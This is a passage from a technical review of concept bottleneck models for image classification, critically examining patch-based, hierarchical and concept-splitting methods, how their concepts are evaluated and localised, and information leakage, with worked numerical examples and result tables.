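| Whole image, with indicators | 78.9% (19%) | 64.6% (13%) | 76.6% (14%) |
| Patches, with indicators | 59.6% (58%) | 42.3% (67%) | 58.2% (26%) |
| Coarse-to-fine, high level | 77.8% (42%) | 64.0% (48%) | 77.4% (27%) |
| Coarse-to-fine, low level | 72.0% (24%) | 57.1% (28%) | 78.5% (15%) |

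Linking the levels improved the patch-level predictions. On ImageNet, their accuracy rose from 58.2% to 78.5%, slightly above that of the high level. On the bird dataset, it rose from 59.6% to 72.0%, and to 73.2% in the 2024 version. The link also reduced the share of active concepts at the patch level, but at the high level that share roughly doubled on ImageNet and more than doubled on the other two datasets.

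The patches did not help much with the birds, even though telling species apart often depends on small details. Predictions from the whole image were still more accurate than those from the patches, and a simple classifier on CLIP's whole-image vector did better than both.

Panousis and colleagues attribute the gain at the patch level to context, since the high level indicates which details are relevant. However, the mask depends on which high-level concepts are active in the whole image, so it can carry information about the label that no patch contains. A patch-level classifier could use this information even if its own concepts meant little. Replacing the low-level concepts with random phrases, as Wang and Paschke did in their tree, would help show how much the concepts themselves contribute.

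With unlinked patches, adding the indicators increased accuracy on the birds from 39.1% to 59.6%, although the concepts and their similarities stayed the same. The pattern of which concepts are on or off must therefore carry a lot of information about the species, and the model learned that pattern from labels alone.

### How many patches?

Smaller patches can isolate finer details but leave CLIP with less to recognise. The 2024 version used 16 patches instead of nine. Over ten training runs on the birds, it averaged 79.5% at the high level and 73.6% at the low level, compared with 77.8% and 72.0% in the 2023 version. The standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.22 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of patches may not be the only cause, because the maximum number of passes through the training data also fell from 2,000 to 1,000.

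Training time doesn't rule out finer grids. On a single graphics processor, training on the birds or scenes took about 7 minutes with four or nine patches, 20 minutes with 64 and 30 minutes with 256. The more serious constraint is probably CLIP's ability to recognize small patches. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared patch sizes in a different model that also uses CLIP to match patches with concepts. When they reduced the patches from 56 to 32 pixels across, the highlighted region covered 44% of the correct body part on average, down from 51%. They explain that a 32-pixel patch is often too small for CLIP to identify which part of the bird it shows. Classification accuracy barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

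### Comparing the active concepts with the annotations

High accuracy doesn't show that a model switched on the right concepts. CUB and SUN have human annotations for their low-level concepts, so Panousis and colleagues compared the indicators with them. The simplest measure is matching accuracy, the share of concepts on which the model and the annotators agree. They also used the Jaccard index,

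J = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁),

where M₁₁ is the number of concepts on both lists, M₁₀ the number only the model switched on, and M₀₁ the number only the annotators marked. Concepts that both leave out don't count.

The Jaccard index leaves out concepts that are absent from both lists, which matters because most concepts are absent from most images. In the 2024 version, matching accuracy on the birds was 81.0%, but the Jaccard index for individual images was only 17.6%. An image with these values would have about 13 of the 312 concepts on both lists and 59 on just one. A model that always answered "absent" could score about 90% on matching accuracy, as it could on Koh and colleagues' concept accuracy, but its Jaccard index would be zero.

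Matching accuracy also exaggerates the benefit of the hierarchy. This table shows the 2023 results, with matching accuracy first and the Jaccard index second. "Per image" compares the indicators with the annotations of each photograph, and "per class" compares them with the typical attributes of its species or scene type.

| Model | CUB, per image | CUB, per class | SUN, per image | SUN, per class |
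|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, whole image | 36.2% / 9.5% | 39.0% / 17.2% | 48.5% / 15.7% | 51.4% / 26.0% |
| Single-level, patches | 17.7% / 10.4% | 25.8% / 19.6% | 20.7% / 15.0% | 31.0% / 26.7% |
| Coarse-to-fine | 81.0% / 16.1% | 79.9% / 27.2% | 49.9% / 16.8% | 53.1% / 28.2% |

For individual bird photographs, the hierarchy raised matching accuracy from 36.2% to 81.0%, but raised the Jaccard index by less than seven percentage points. Much of the apparent improvement came from switching off absent concepts. On the scenes, the Jaccard index rose by only about one percentage point.

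Even the smaller gain isn't a fair measure of the hierarchy's benefit. For the birds and scenes, Panousis and colleagues built the table B from the annotated attributes of each class, although they say it needs no human labels. The coarse-to-fine model therefore had information about which attributes go with which species that the single-level models lacked.

The coarse-to-fine model's indicators agreed better with the typical attributes of a class than with the annotations of the individual photograph (27.2% against 16.1% on the birds). A model that marks an elephant's usual features as present, whether or not they are visible, would produce this pattern. The pattern may have a less worrying cause, since the single-level models show it too and overlap is easier if the class lists are longer. The per-image annotations also contain mistakes, so even a perfect detector wouldn't reach 100%.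 Still, an index of 16% or 18% is weak evidence that a low-level concept is on because it is visible.

### Class names as high-level concepts

The high-level concepts in these experiments are the class names, which for the birds are the 200 species the model has to choose between. The coarse-to-fine model's whole-image explanation uses no other concepts. The label-free method filters out such names, because "black tern" doesn't explain a prediction of "black tern".

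It also uses many of them at once. In the ten runs on the birds, an average of 52% of the high-level concepts were active, or about 104 species names for a photograph of one bird. This also undermines the account of the mask. In the example with the cat, one active concept ruled out bricks and eggs, but with 104 species active, almost every attribute probably belongs to at least one of them, so the mask can exclude very little. It can still give more weight to attributes that many of the active species share.

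The low-level concepts are more informative, at least for the birds and scenes, where they come from human annotators. For ImageNet, Panousis and colleagues picked 20 concepts per class at random from a set generated by a language model, and many of these describe things no patch can show. The concepts their model found include "prone to barking" and "devoted to its family" for the Sussex spaniel, and "found in tropical areas" for the Arctic fox, which is also false. Panousis and colleagues present such lists as evidence that the model keeps relevant concepts and finds new ones from other classes, and some entries support this, such as "black nose" for the spaniel.

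When Panousis and colleagues analyzed the indicators, they found that high-level concepts with a higher CLIP similarity were more likely to be on. At the low level, the concepts most often on had middling similarities. They suggest that the same concepts describe many patches well, so the model switches on less similar ones to get a more useful signal for classification. If so, the model often switches on low-level concepts because they help to separate the classes, even when other concepts describe the patch better.

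Panousis and colleagues emphasise the model's dependence on CLIP as a limitation. If CLIP's vectors don't capture how an image or patch relates to a concept, the model can't correct this, and the options are to fine-tune or replace CLIP. The problem is worse for patches because CLIP learned from whole images and their accompanying texts, and patches rarely have captions of their own. They suggest replacing the square patches with superpixels, which are irregular groups of similar neighbouring pixels, or using Region-CLIP, a vision-language model for image regions.

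### Finding concepts in the right place

The Jaccard index measures whether a model activates the right concepts, but not whether it finds them in the right part of the image. A model could activate "red tail" because of a patch showing the head and still get full credit. Testing for this error requires localisation, which means comparing the image region that produced a concept's score with the region where the concept appears.

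Ordinary concept bottleneck models are bad at locating concepts in the image. Saralajew and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which, across eight networks, most concepts of standard models responded most strongly away from the annotated body part. They also tested a concept embedding model on images in which the relevant part of each bird was blurred. The concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A user reading the concept scores would hardly notice that the part had been blurred.

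A concept score computed from a small patch of the image can still rely on the wrong body part. Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which every concept score comes from one 33-by-33-pixel patch, and checked whether the patch lay close to the correct part. With the majority-vote labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail, because the head is very distinctive and every bird of a species has the same labels. With per-image labels, the figure fell to 59% for head concepts and rose to 46% for body concepts, while tail and leg concepts remained poor at 8% and 4%.

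The coarse-to-fine model may have the same problem, because its low-level indicators also learn from the species label and it takes each class's score from the patch where that class scores highest. For many birds, that patch could well be the head, whatever the active concepts are called. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test the coarse-to-fine model, so this is an inference from a similar design.

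Several later models address localisation more directly. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) draw a red circle around one of 49 positions in an image, score the whole image with CLIP, and repeat this for every position. They then train a new layer on a frozen network to reproduce these scores as a 7-by-7 map for each concept. CLIP tends to focus on the circled area but still has the context that a cropped patch lacks. That context could also bring back the tusks problem, since the elephant remains visible wherever the circle is.

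The maps let a user correct a concept in one region of an image without changing it elsewhere. For example, the model misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter, and the maps showed that the concepts it had detected in the lights were mainly about signs. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. In a test on 4,276 ImageNet photographs, the maps separated the main object from the background with 76.9% pixel accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the best of six established heatmap methods. However, the concepts in that test were class names, so it measured how well the model locates whole objects, such as a goose, rather than parts, such as its beak.

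Jeon and colleagues tested concepts for individual parts. Their model uses CLIP to shortlist concepts for each patch, learns a typical image feature for every concept, and penalises concept scores that depend on regions unlike that feature. The table shows how often the highlighted area contained the annotated part, or the lesion in the skin images.

| Model | Birds | ImageNet animals | Cars | Skin disease |
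|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 65% | 57% | 38% | 87% |
| VLG-CBM | 54% | 55% | 21% | 65% |
| Jeon and colleagues | 72% | 82% | 72% | 85% |

VLG-CBM had the lowest figure on every dataset, although it trains on labels from an object detector that draws a box around each concept. Training a network to detect that a concept is somewhere in the image is evidently not enough to make it locate the concept correctly. Jeon and colleagues' model did much better on the animals and cars, but not on the skin images, where the label-free model did slightly better.

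Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the relevant part and measured how much of the concept's score remained. On the birds, their model kept 79% of the score, compared with 87% for the label-free model and 90% for VLG-CBM. On the skin images, the figures were 66%, 81% and 89%. Even in the best of these models, most of the evidence for a concept seems to come from elsewhere in the image. They add that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to identify fine details.

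A stricter approach fixes in advance which part of the image each concept may use. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to one anatomical part, so a wing concept can use only the features collected for the wing. It contrasts this with DOT-CBM, which learns a soft matching between patches and concepts and could in principle match any concept with any patch. A fixed assignment prevents the model from using the head's features as evidence for a wing concept, if the features collected for the wing do come from the wing. This approach suits birds, which all have the same parts, but would be harder to apply to skin lesions, where a pigment network has no fixed place.

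## Finding sub-concepts inside a learned concept

Concept splitting looks for finer concepts inside a coarse one that a model has already learned. For example, it might find "contains onions" inside "contains vegetables". It is meant for distinctions that a dataset's labels leave out. A skin-lesion dataset might record whether each lesion has a pigment network but not whether the network is typical or atypical. Dividing the image into patches or parts won't recover that distinction, and new annotations are expensive. Concept splitting only works if the model stores more about each concept than a single number.

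### Two vectors for one concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced concept embeddings, which make this possible. For every concept, the model computes c⁺, the vector for "present", and c⁻, the vector for "absent". A small scoring function, shared by all concepts, turns the two vectors into a probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes them:

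c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

In the bird model each vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

Training simulates corrections by giving each concept's predicted p a 25% chance, at each step, of being replaced by its true value, 1 or 0. When p is replaced by 1, the label predictor receives only c⁺, so the label error adjusts c⁺ but not c⁻. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these random interventions made the trained model respond much better to real corrections, and that raising the probability above 25% added little benefit.

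A vector can hold finer information than a score. Suppose two kitchen photographs, one with onions and one with carrots, both score 0.9 for "contains vegetables". A label predictor that receives only this score can't distinguish them. But suppose c⁺ is (1, 0) for the onions and (0, 1) for the carrots, and c⁻ is (−1, −1) for both. The mixed vectors are then (0.8, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.8). The concept annotations only require both photographs to get a high p, but if the label is a recipe, training also rewards any difference between the vectors that helps to predict it.

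*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, ICLR 2026) shows how large the effect can be, using images that each contain two handwritten digits from 0 to 6 and are labelled with their sum. The only concepts are whether the first digit is greater than 3 and whether the second is. If all digits are equally common, someone who knew only those two answers and always guessed the most likely sum would be right for 13 of the 49 possible pairs, or about 27%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 23% accuracy. A concept embedding model with the same two concepts reached 92%, so its vectors must carry information about the digits themselves.

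This is leakage, since a number "greater than 3" need not be 6. Concept splitting tries to find the extra information and give it its own label.

However, the extra information may not describe anything visible. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a bird model on 28 of the 112 concepts, then used its vectors to predict the other 84. A linear classifier got 94.3% of the values right, compared with 91.8% for a model of the same size whose extra numbers formed a side channel. Both figures are inflated because most concepts are absent from most birds, so guessing "absent" is usually right. The majority-vote labels are also the same for every bird of a species, so vectors that identify the species would be enough to predict the missing concepts. When the researchers plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds of the same species lay close together within the "present" and "absent" groups.

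### Turning the vectors into labels

Concept splitting works as follows:

1. Train a concept embedding model on the coarse concepts. Run it on the training images and store the mixed vector and the probability p for each concept.
2. Sort the vectors for "contains vegetables" into two groups, those with p above 0.5 and the rest.
3. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on each group.
4. Treat every feature of an autoencoder as a candidate sub-concept. Label an image "present" if the feature is active for it and "absent" if it isn't. Every image in the other group also gets "absent".
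5. Train a new model on the original labels and the new ones.

Without the sorting, the search might find "contains vegetables" again, because the mixing already separates images with the concept from images without it. The group without the parent concept yields negative sub-concepts, which can occur only when the parent is absent. If the parent is "the shape is a polygon", then "square" is a positive sub-concept and "circle" is a negative one.

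The autoencoders have a dictionary of 12,288 features and are trained with a target average of 32 active features per vector. Each vector has only 16 entries, half the target number of active features. The representation is therefore sparse only relative to the dictionary, and the features can divide up a concept in many different ways.

The features have no names at this stage. A person can interpret one by looking at images that activate it strongly. In the digit experiment, a random sample of 16 labelled images made it obvious that one sub-concept meant "the top digit is a 6".

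### The parent's probability

The new model is a hierarchical concept embedding model, which builds each parent from its sub-concepts. Every sub-concept j has a vector cⱼ and a probability pⱼ. The parent's "present" vector is the weighted sum

c⁺ = Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

over the positive sub-concepts, and its "absent" vector is the same kind of sum over the negative ones. Write p⁺ for the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and p⁻ for the highest among the negative ones. The parent's probability is

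p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

The model uses a smooth approximation of the maximum to provide a gradient for training. If onions score 0.9, carrots 0.8 and the most likely negative sub-concept 0.1, the parent concept's score is ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.1)) = 0.9.

Hill and colleagues justify the formula by saying that a parent can be present only if one of its positive sub-concepts is. A kitchen can't contain vegetables without containing some particular vegetable, but the formula also requires the model to have a sub-concept for that vegetable. Suppose it has sub-concepts for onions and carrots but none for courgettes, and a photograph shows only a courgette. Onions and carrots each score 0.05. The parent's highest possible score is ½(0.05 + 1) = 0.525, which it gets if every negative sub-concept scores 0. If any negative sub-concept scores above 0.05, the parent scores below 0.5 and the model predicts no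 vegetables.

Training can't easily fix this. The annotation "contains vegetables" raises the highest sub-concept probability. If that is the probability for onions, the label for onions lowers it again.

The formula also doesn't guarantee the consistency rule, which says that a parent is present whenever its child is. If onions score 0.9 and a negative sub-concept scores 0.6, the parent scores 0.65, lower than onions, its child. The training labels discourage such combinations.

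### Comparing the sub-concepts with held-out annotations

To test whether the sub-concepts match anything a person would name, Hill and colleagues used five datasets with fine-grained annotations. They withheld these annotations from the first model and kept them in a "concept bank". They matched each concept in the bank to the candidate sub-concept whose labels agreed with it best, if the area under the ROC curve was above 0.7. Finally, they trained the hierarchical model on the matched sub-concepts and measured the area again on test images.

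The control in this table is a hierarchical model with the same architecture but no labels for its sub-concepts.

| Dataset | Example of a given concept | Held-out sub-concepts | Control | With concept splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | First digit is greater than 3 | Which digit it is | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | Shape is a polygon | Square, triangle, hexagon | 0.88 | 0.93 |
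| Birds (CUB) | A body part has a light colour | Its actual colour | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Animals | Patterned | Patches, spots, stripes | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PseudoKitchens | Contains fruit | Apple, pear, banana and others | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Hill and colleagues created PseudoKitchens, a dataset of 12,000 computer-generated kitchen images, for this work. The task is to identify which of ten recipes is being made from the visible ingredients, drawn from a set of 29. The software varies the kitchen, lighting and camera position. Because it places every object, the annotations contain no human errors and mark the exact pixels of each visible ingredient. The first model learns group concepts such as "contains vegetables", and the bank holds the five individual vegetables.

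However, a feature can match the label "contains potatoes" without detecting potatoes. The recipe for chips always includes potatoes, along with oil, flour, garlic and spice, while vegetable pasta and risotto include them only sometimes. Suppose pasta and risotto each contain potatoes 60% of the time, as they would if every number of vegetables from one to five were equally likely. A feature that detected only the chips recipe would then identify about 45% of the images with potatoes, with no false positives. Its area under the curve would be about 0.73, above the threshold of 0.7. The pixel annotations could show whether a feature responds to the potato itself, but the scores in the table use only labels for whole images.

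The bird and animal scores have a similar weakness. Every image in a class gets the same annotations, so a feature that responds to zebras and tigers would match "stripes" even in images where the stripes are out of view.

It's also unclear how much the hierarchy contributes. Hill and colleagues gave the discovered labels to an ordinary concept embedding model, with parents and sub-concepts side by side, and its areas under the curve matched the hierarchical model's to two decimal places on all five datasets. On the bird dataset, the ordinary model predicted the species correctly 79% of the time and the hierarchical one 74%. The labels from concept splitting therefore explain the agreement with the bank, and any argument for the hierarchical architecture has to be based on interventions.

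### The sub-concepts that matched nothing

Hill and colleagues excluded every candidate without a match in the concept bank when they trained and evaluated the hierarchical model. The averages in the table therefore measure how well the model predicts the sub-concepts it successfully discovered. They don't measure how often discovery succeeds, so an autoencoder could produce thousands of meaningless features without lowering them.

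Concepts that the method failed to find don't lower the reported average either. If three of the five vegetables had matches, with areas of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the reported average would be 0.90. Counting the two missing vegetables as 0.5, the level of random guessing, would lower it to 0.74.

The selection also relies on fine annotations, which someone using the method in practice wouldn't have. Concept splitting produces its candidates without them, but Hill and colleagues used them to choose among as many as 12,288 candidates in each group. Without the annotations, a person would have to look through the candidates and decide which ones are meaningful. The control goes through a similar matching process, but it has only as many sub-concepts as the finished model, so part of its disadvantage may come from having fewer candidates.

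A second version of the method groups the vectors into clusters instead of training an autoencoder. It assigns every cluster to its closest concept in the bank, however weak the match, so it discards none. The areas were still 0.94 for the digits and shapes, 0.90 for the birds and 0.86 for the kitchens, so the high scores can't be due only to discarding bad candidates. However, this version still doesn't penalise missing concepts, and it merges clusters that match the same concept. It did slightly worse than the autoencoder on the kitchens, perhaps because an image can belong to only one cluster while a kitchen can contain several vegetables.

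Discarding candidates can also make the parent's probability too low. If the candidate for courgettes has no match above 0.7, the hierarchical model has no courgette sub-concept, and its score for "contains vegetables" can't exceed about one half for a photograph of a courgette. The results don't rule this out. The average area for the given concepts on PseudoKitchens was 0.91, against 0.92 for the original model, but only three of those 20 concepts are groups with sub-concepts in the bank. The area also depends only on how the model ranks images, so a model that gave 0.525 to every photograph of a courgette and 0.4 to every photograph without vegetables would still rank them perfectly.

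### Twenty people judge the names

ImageNet has no annotations for fine-grained concepts, so Hill and colleagues asked people to judge the discovered sub-concepts. The given concepts were 55 broad categories from WordNet, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". To name a sub-concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate CLIP's vectors for images with the sub-concept from those without it. They then ran CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words through the classifier and chose the word with the highest score.

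The 20 participants were mainly students and colleagues, along with friends and family of the researchers. Some questions asked whether a sub-concept's name was an example of its parent concept. Others showed an image that concept splitting had labelled with a sub-concept and asked whether the image showed, for instance, "ships". Random words and random images served as controls.

| What participants judged | Yes | No | Not sure | "They are the same" |
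|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of sub-concepts | 60.6% | 27.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Random words | 3.8% | 91.3% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Images labelled with the sub-concept | 54.8% | 38.7% | 6.5% | |
| Random images | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.2% | |

Hill and colleagues report that participants found the names related to their parent concepts 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for random words. Both figures count answers of "they are the same" as well as "yes", although a word that means the same as the parent doesn't name a sub-concept. Only 60.6% of answers confirmed that the name was an example of the parent.

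The differences from the controls are far too large to be due to chance, but the controls are a weak comparison because an image drawn at random from 1,000 classes will rarely show ships. A harder comparison, with random photographs of other vehicles, would have tested whether the sub-concept is more specific than "vehicle".

The 38.7% of answers that rejected an image's label probably matter more to a user, because an explanation that lists "ships" for a picture without ships is wrong whatever the cause. Either the feature mixes unrelated images or it is coherent but has the wrong name, and this study's results don't distinguish between the two.

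### Confirming the onions

A user can correct a hierarchical model at either level. Marking "contains vegetables" as present makes the model use the parent's "present" vector, which still contains the predicted mixture of onions, carrots and other sub-concepts. Marking it as absent switches to the "absent" vector, so onions and carrots no longer affect the label. This avoids a problem in flat models, where a user can switch off "animal" and leave "dog" active. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the same problem and addresses it by switching off every concept that the geometry of the text vectors places under the parent.

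The model handles a correction differently depending on whether the user marks a sub-concept absent or present. If the user says there are no onions, the model sets the onion probability to 0 and leaves the other sub-concepts unchanged. If the user says there are onions, the model sets the onion probability to 1, marks the parent as present and sets every other positive sub-concept to 0, so the parent's vector becomes the onion vector alone.

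That makes sense for digits, because a 6 can't also be a 5, but not for the researchers' own example of vegetables. Suppose a kitchen contains both onions and carrots, with an onion vector of (1, 0) and a carrot vector of (0, 1). The model's predictions of 0.9 and 0.8 give a "present" vector of (0.9, 0.8), which represents both. When the user confirms the onions, the vector becomes (1, 0) and the carrots disappear. If she then confirms the carrots, the same rule gives (0, 1) and removes the onions, so the model can't represent both confirmations even though both are true.

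The missing carrots could change the predicted recipe. In PseudoKitchens, both chilli and risotto contain onions, rice, garlic, oil and spice, but only risotto can contain carrots. If the mince or cheese is hard to see, the carrots may be the best evidence against chilli, and confirming the onions would remove that evidence.

In the experiments, correcting sub-concepts still tended to raise accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced it. On the bird and PseudoKitchens datasets, it helped the hierarchical model more than the flat one with the same discovered labels, possibly because confirming a sub-concept also corrects its parent. Corrections to the given concepts worked equally well in both models. The simulated expert took its answers from the matched annotations, so these results also cover only sub-concepts that had a match.

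An earlier version of the method was much less successful. In the 2024 workshop paper *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik clustered the vectors and added one discovered concept at a time, retraining the model after each. Correcting the discovered concepts barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. One concept in the digit experiment was named "the second digit is one", but surprisingly few of the images labelled with it had a zero as their first digit. Marking such a concept as present also gives the label predictor information about the first digit that the user never meant to provide.

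### A third level

Some sub-concepts have sub-concepts of their own, such as red apples among apples. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends concept splitting to these nested sub-concepts with a two-level autoencoder. Each top-level feature has its own smaller dictionary, whose features can be active only when the top-level feature is active.

The hierarchical model also changes in two ways that address the problems with vegetables. The new model computes the parent's probability from the parent's own two vectors, so failing to discover the courgette sub-concept no longer limits that probability. It also joins the sub-concepts' vectors end to end before compressing them, instead of adding them up. Onions and carrots then have separate places in the combined vector, so confirming one doesn't necessarily erase the other.

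To test the third level, Hill and colleagues made a new version of PseudoKitchens with five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. Some recipes depend on the variety. Apple crumble takes only one variety of apple and salad takes only the other four, while fruit salad and smoothies can contain any of them. Storing the variety in its vectors therefore helps the model identify the recipe, which might not be the case if every apple suited every recipe. The average area under the curve was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. The method found matches for most, but not all, of the varieties in every run.

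Correcting some of the discovered concepts still lowered accuracy, particularly in the new kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. For example, the simulated expert gives the right answer for "red apple", but this answer activates a vector trained on the autoencoder's labels, which may describe something slightly different.

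## Information leakage and the faithfulness of concept explanations

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, even when it always classifies that concept correctly. Suppose a concept predictor scores "bone spur" above 0.5 for every knee that has one and below 0.5 for every knee that doesn't, so its concept accuracy is 100%. Knees with spurs score 0.9 at a specialist clinic and 0.6 at a general hospital because the x-ray machines differ. Of the knees with spurs, 80% have severe arthritis at the clinic and 30% at the hospital. Both sites contribute the same number of knees with spurs.

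A label predictor that receives only "spur: yes" must give all these knees the same label, and the most accurate label is "severe". A label predictor that receives the score can reserve "severe" for scores above 0.75, which separates the two hospitals.

| Hospital | Score | Severe | Right, from yes or no | Right, from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 0.9 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
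| General hospital | 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Both | | 55% | 55% | 75% |

The extra 20 percentage points come from leakage, because the name of the hospital is not part of what "bone spur" means. The explanation "not severe, because the bone spur score is low" leaves out the real reason. Leakage also interferes with corrections, because confirming a concept that the model already had right can make its prediction worse. If a radiologist at the general hospital agrees with the model that there is a spur and sets the score to 1, the label changes to "severe", which is wrong for 70% of these patients.

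Mutual information, written I(A; B), gives a more exact definition. It measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and is zero if A reveals nothing about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage, following a distinction drawn in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). With cⱼ as the true value of concept j and ĉⱼ as its predicted score:

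- task leakage means that I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)
- inter-concept leakage means that I(ĉⱼ; cₗ) > I(cⱼ; cₗ) for some other concept l

Among knees with spurs, the uncertainty about the label is 0.99 bits. Knowing the score reduces it to 0.80 bits, but knowing the true concept value doesn't reduce it, since all of these knees have spurs.

### Soft scores and hard values

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft concepts. In this example, rounding keeps the label predictor from identifying the hospital, but it also discards useful information about uncertainty. A score of 0.6 may mean that the x-ray is blurred, and a label predictor can reasonably give such a score less weight.

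Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage occurs not only in joint training, where the label error shapes the concept scores, but also in sequential training, where the concept predictor never sees a label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one of their tests, in which a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, and explains the leakage geometrically. The concept scores are a projection of the image onto a few directions, and the projection preserves some of the image's structure. For example, an 8 looks more like a 3 than a 1 does, so the concept "is a 3" might score 0.10 for an 8 and 0.01 for a 1. Both scores correctly mean "no", but the difference helps the model tell an even digit from an odd one.

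### Removing nine of the ten concepts

If a model depends on its concepts, removing most of them should make its predictions worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays. They trained models with a single concept and compared them with a label predictor that received that concept's true value. The table gives the error of the predicted grade for three of the ten concepts, and for all ten.

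| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 7 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from concept 10 alone as from all ten concepts, although the true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly. Its score for concept 10 must have contained much more information than the concept itself. The other two schemes performed much closer to the level achieved with the true values. Even the independent model did slightly better than the true values on several concepts, perhaps because a continuous score can show that a case is borderline.

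Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so using the wrong part of the image is a separate fault from leakage. The researchers caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models. The blurring tests by Saralajew and colleagues are stronger evidence of the same problem because they don't depend on saliency maps.

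### Two reasons why leakage pays

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain why joint training would produce a code like this. Their example is a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The concept predictor can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the label predictor can compare the two scores.

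A small change in a concept's predicted probability can lower the label loss far more than it raises the concept loss. In an invented example, the model lowers the probability of "tail" for a cat from 0.98 to 0.95, which raises the concept loss by ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.03. If the difference lets the label predictor go from 50% to 95% confidence in the right answer, the label loss falls by ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, about twenty times as much. With the concept weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the fall in label loss would be about two thousand times the weighted rise in concept loss.

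Havasi and colleagues trace the advantage of soft concepts to two gaps that leakage fills. One is an insufficient concept set. A bottleneck without leakage can match a black-box network only if the concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the label, or

I(y; x | c) = 0,

where the bar means "once c is known". "Fur" and "tail" plainly fail this test. The other gap is a concept predictor that is too simple, because it scores each concept separately. Suppose an image leaves it equally unsure about "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. It gives each a probability of 0.5, and so gives a 25% chance to an animal with both.

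Their remedy keeps hard concepts and fills both gaps with two additions. The model learns a side channel of extra, unnamed yes-or-no values that supplies the missing information. It also predicts the concepts in order, using its earlier predictions, so after predicting "fur" it can rule out "scales". They report that this improved both concept accuracy and the effect of corrections.

A side channel also counts as leakage under broader definitions, but here its location is known. A small extra network estimates the unnamed values from the named concepts alone, which lets a user see what the model would predict without the side channel. It also gives a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts hold. A low score indicates that important concepts are missing from the list.

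### Training a unit to encode nothing else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains a unit zⱼ to make concept j easy to predict, but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, the unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. A single number can hold several pieces of information. For example, its first decimal place could encode the bone spur, and later ones the hospital and the patient's age.

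The condition that ordinary training leaves out is

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0.

Once we know the true value of the concept, the unit's score should give no further information about the image. In the hospital example it gives one more bit, because it identifies which of two equally common hospitals took the x-ray.

The remedy, called a minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a second prediction, from the concept's true value back to the unit. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance from the target. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to raw values of 2.2 and 0.4. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.6 and 6.8, so the penalty pushes the general hospital's value up much more strongly. If both values reached 3, both scores would be 0.95 and would no longer reveal the hospital. Random noise added to each unit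 obscures any small difference that remains. Corrections also become simpler, because a user can set the unit to 3 for "present" or −3 for "absent".

An imperfect concept predictor whose scores reflect its uncertainty can't meet the condition exactly. A blurred x-ray of a knee with a spur should get a less certain score than a sharp one, but this difference reveals something about the image other than whether a spur is present. Enforcing the condition too strictly could suppress uncertainty that a radiologist would want to see.

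Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(z; x), all the information that the concept layer holds about the image. Because z depends only on the image, this quantity splits in two:

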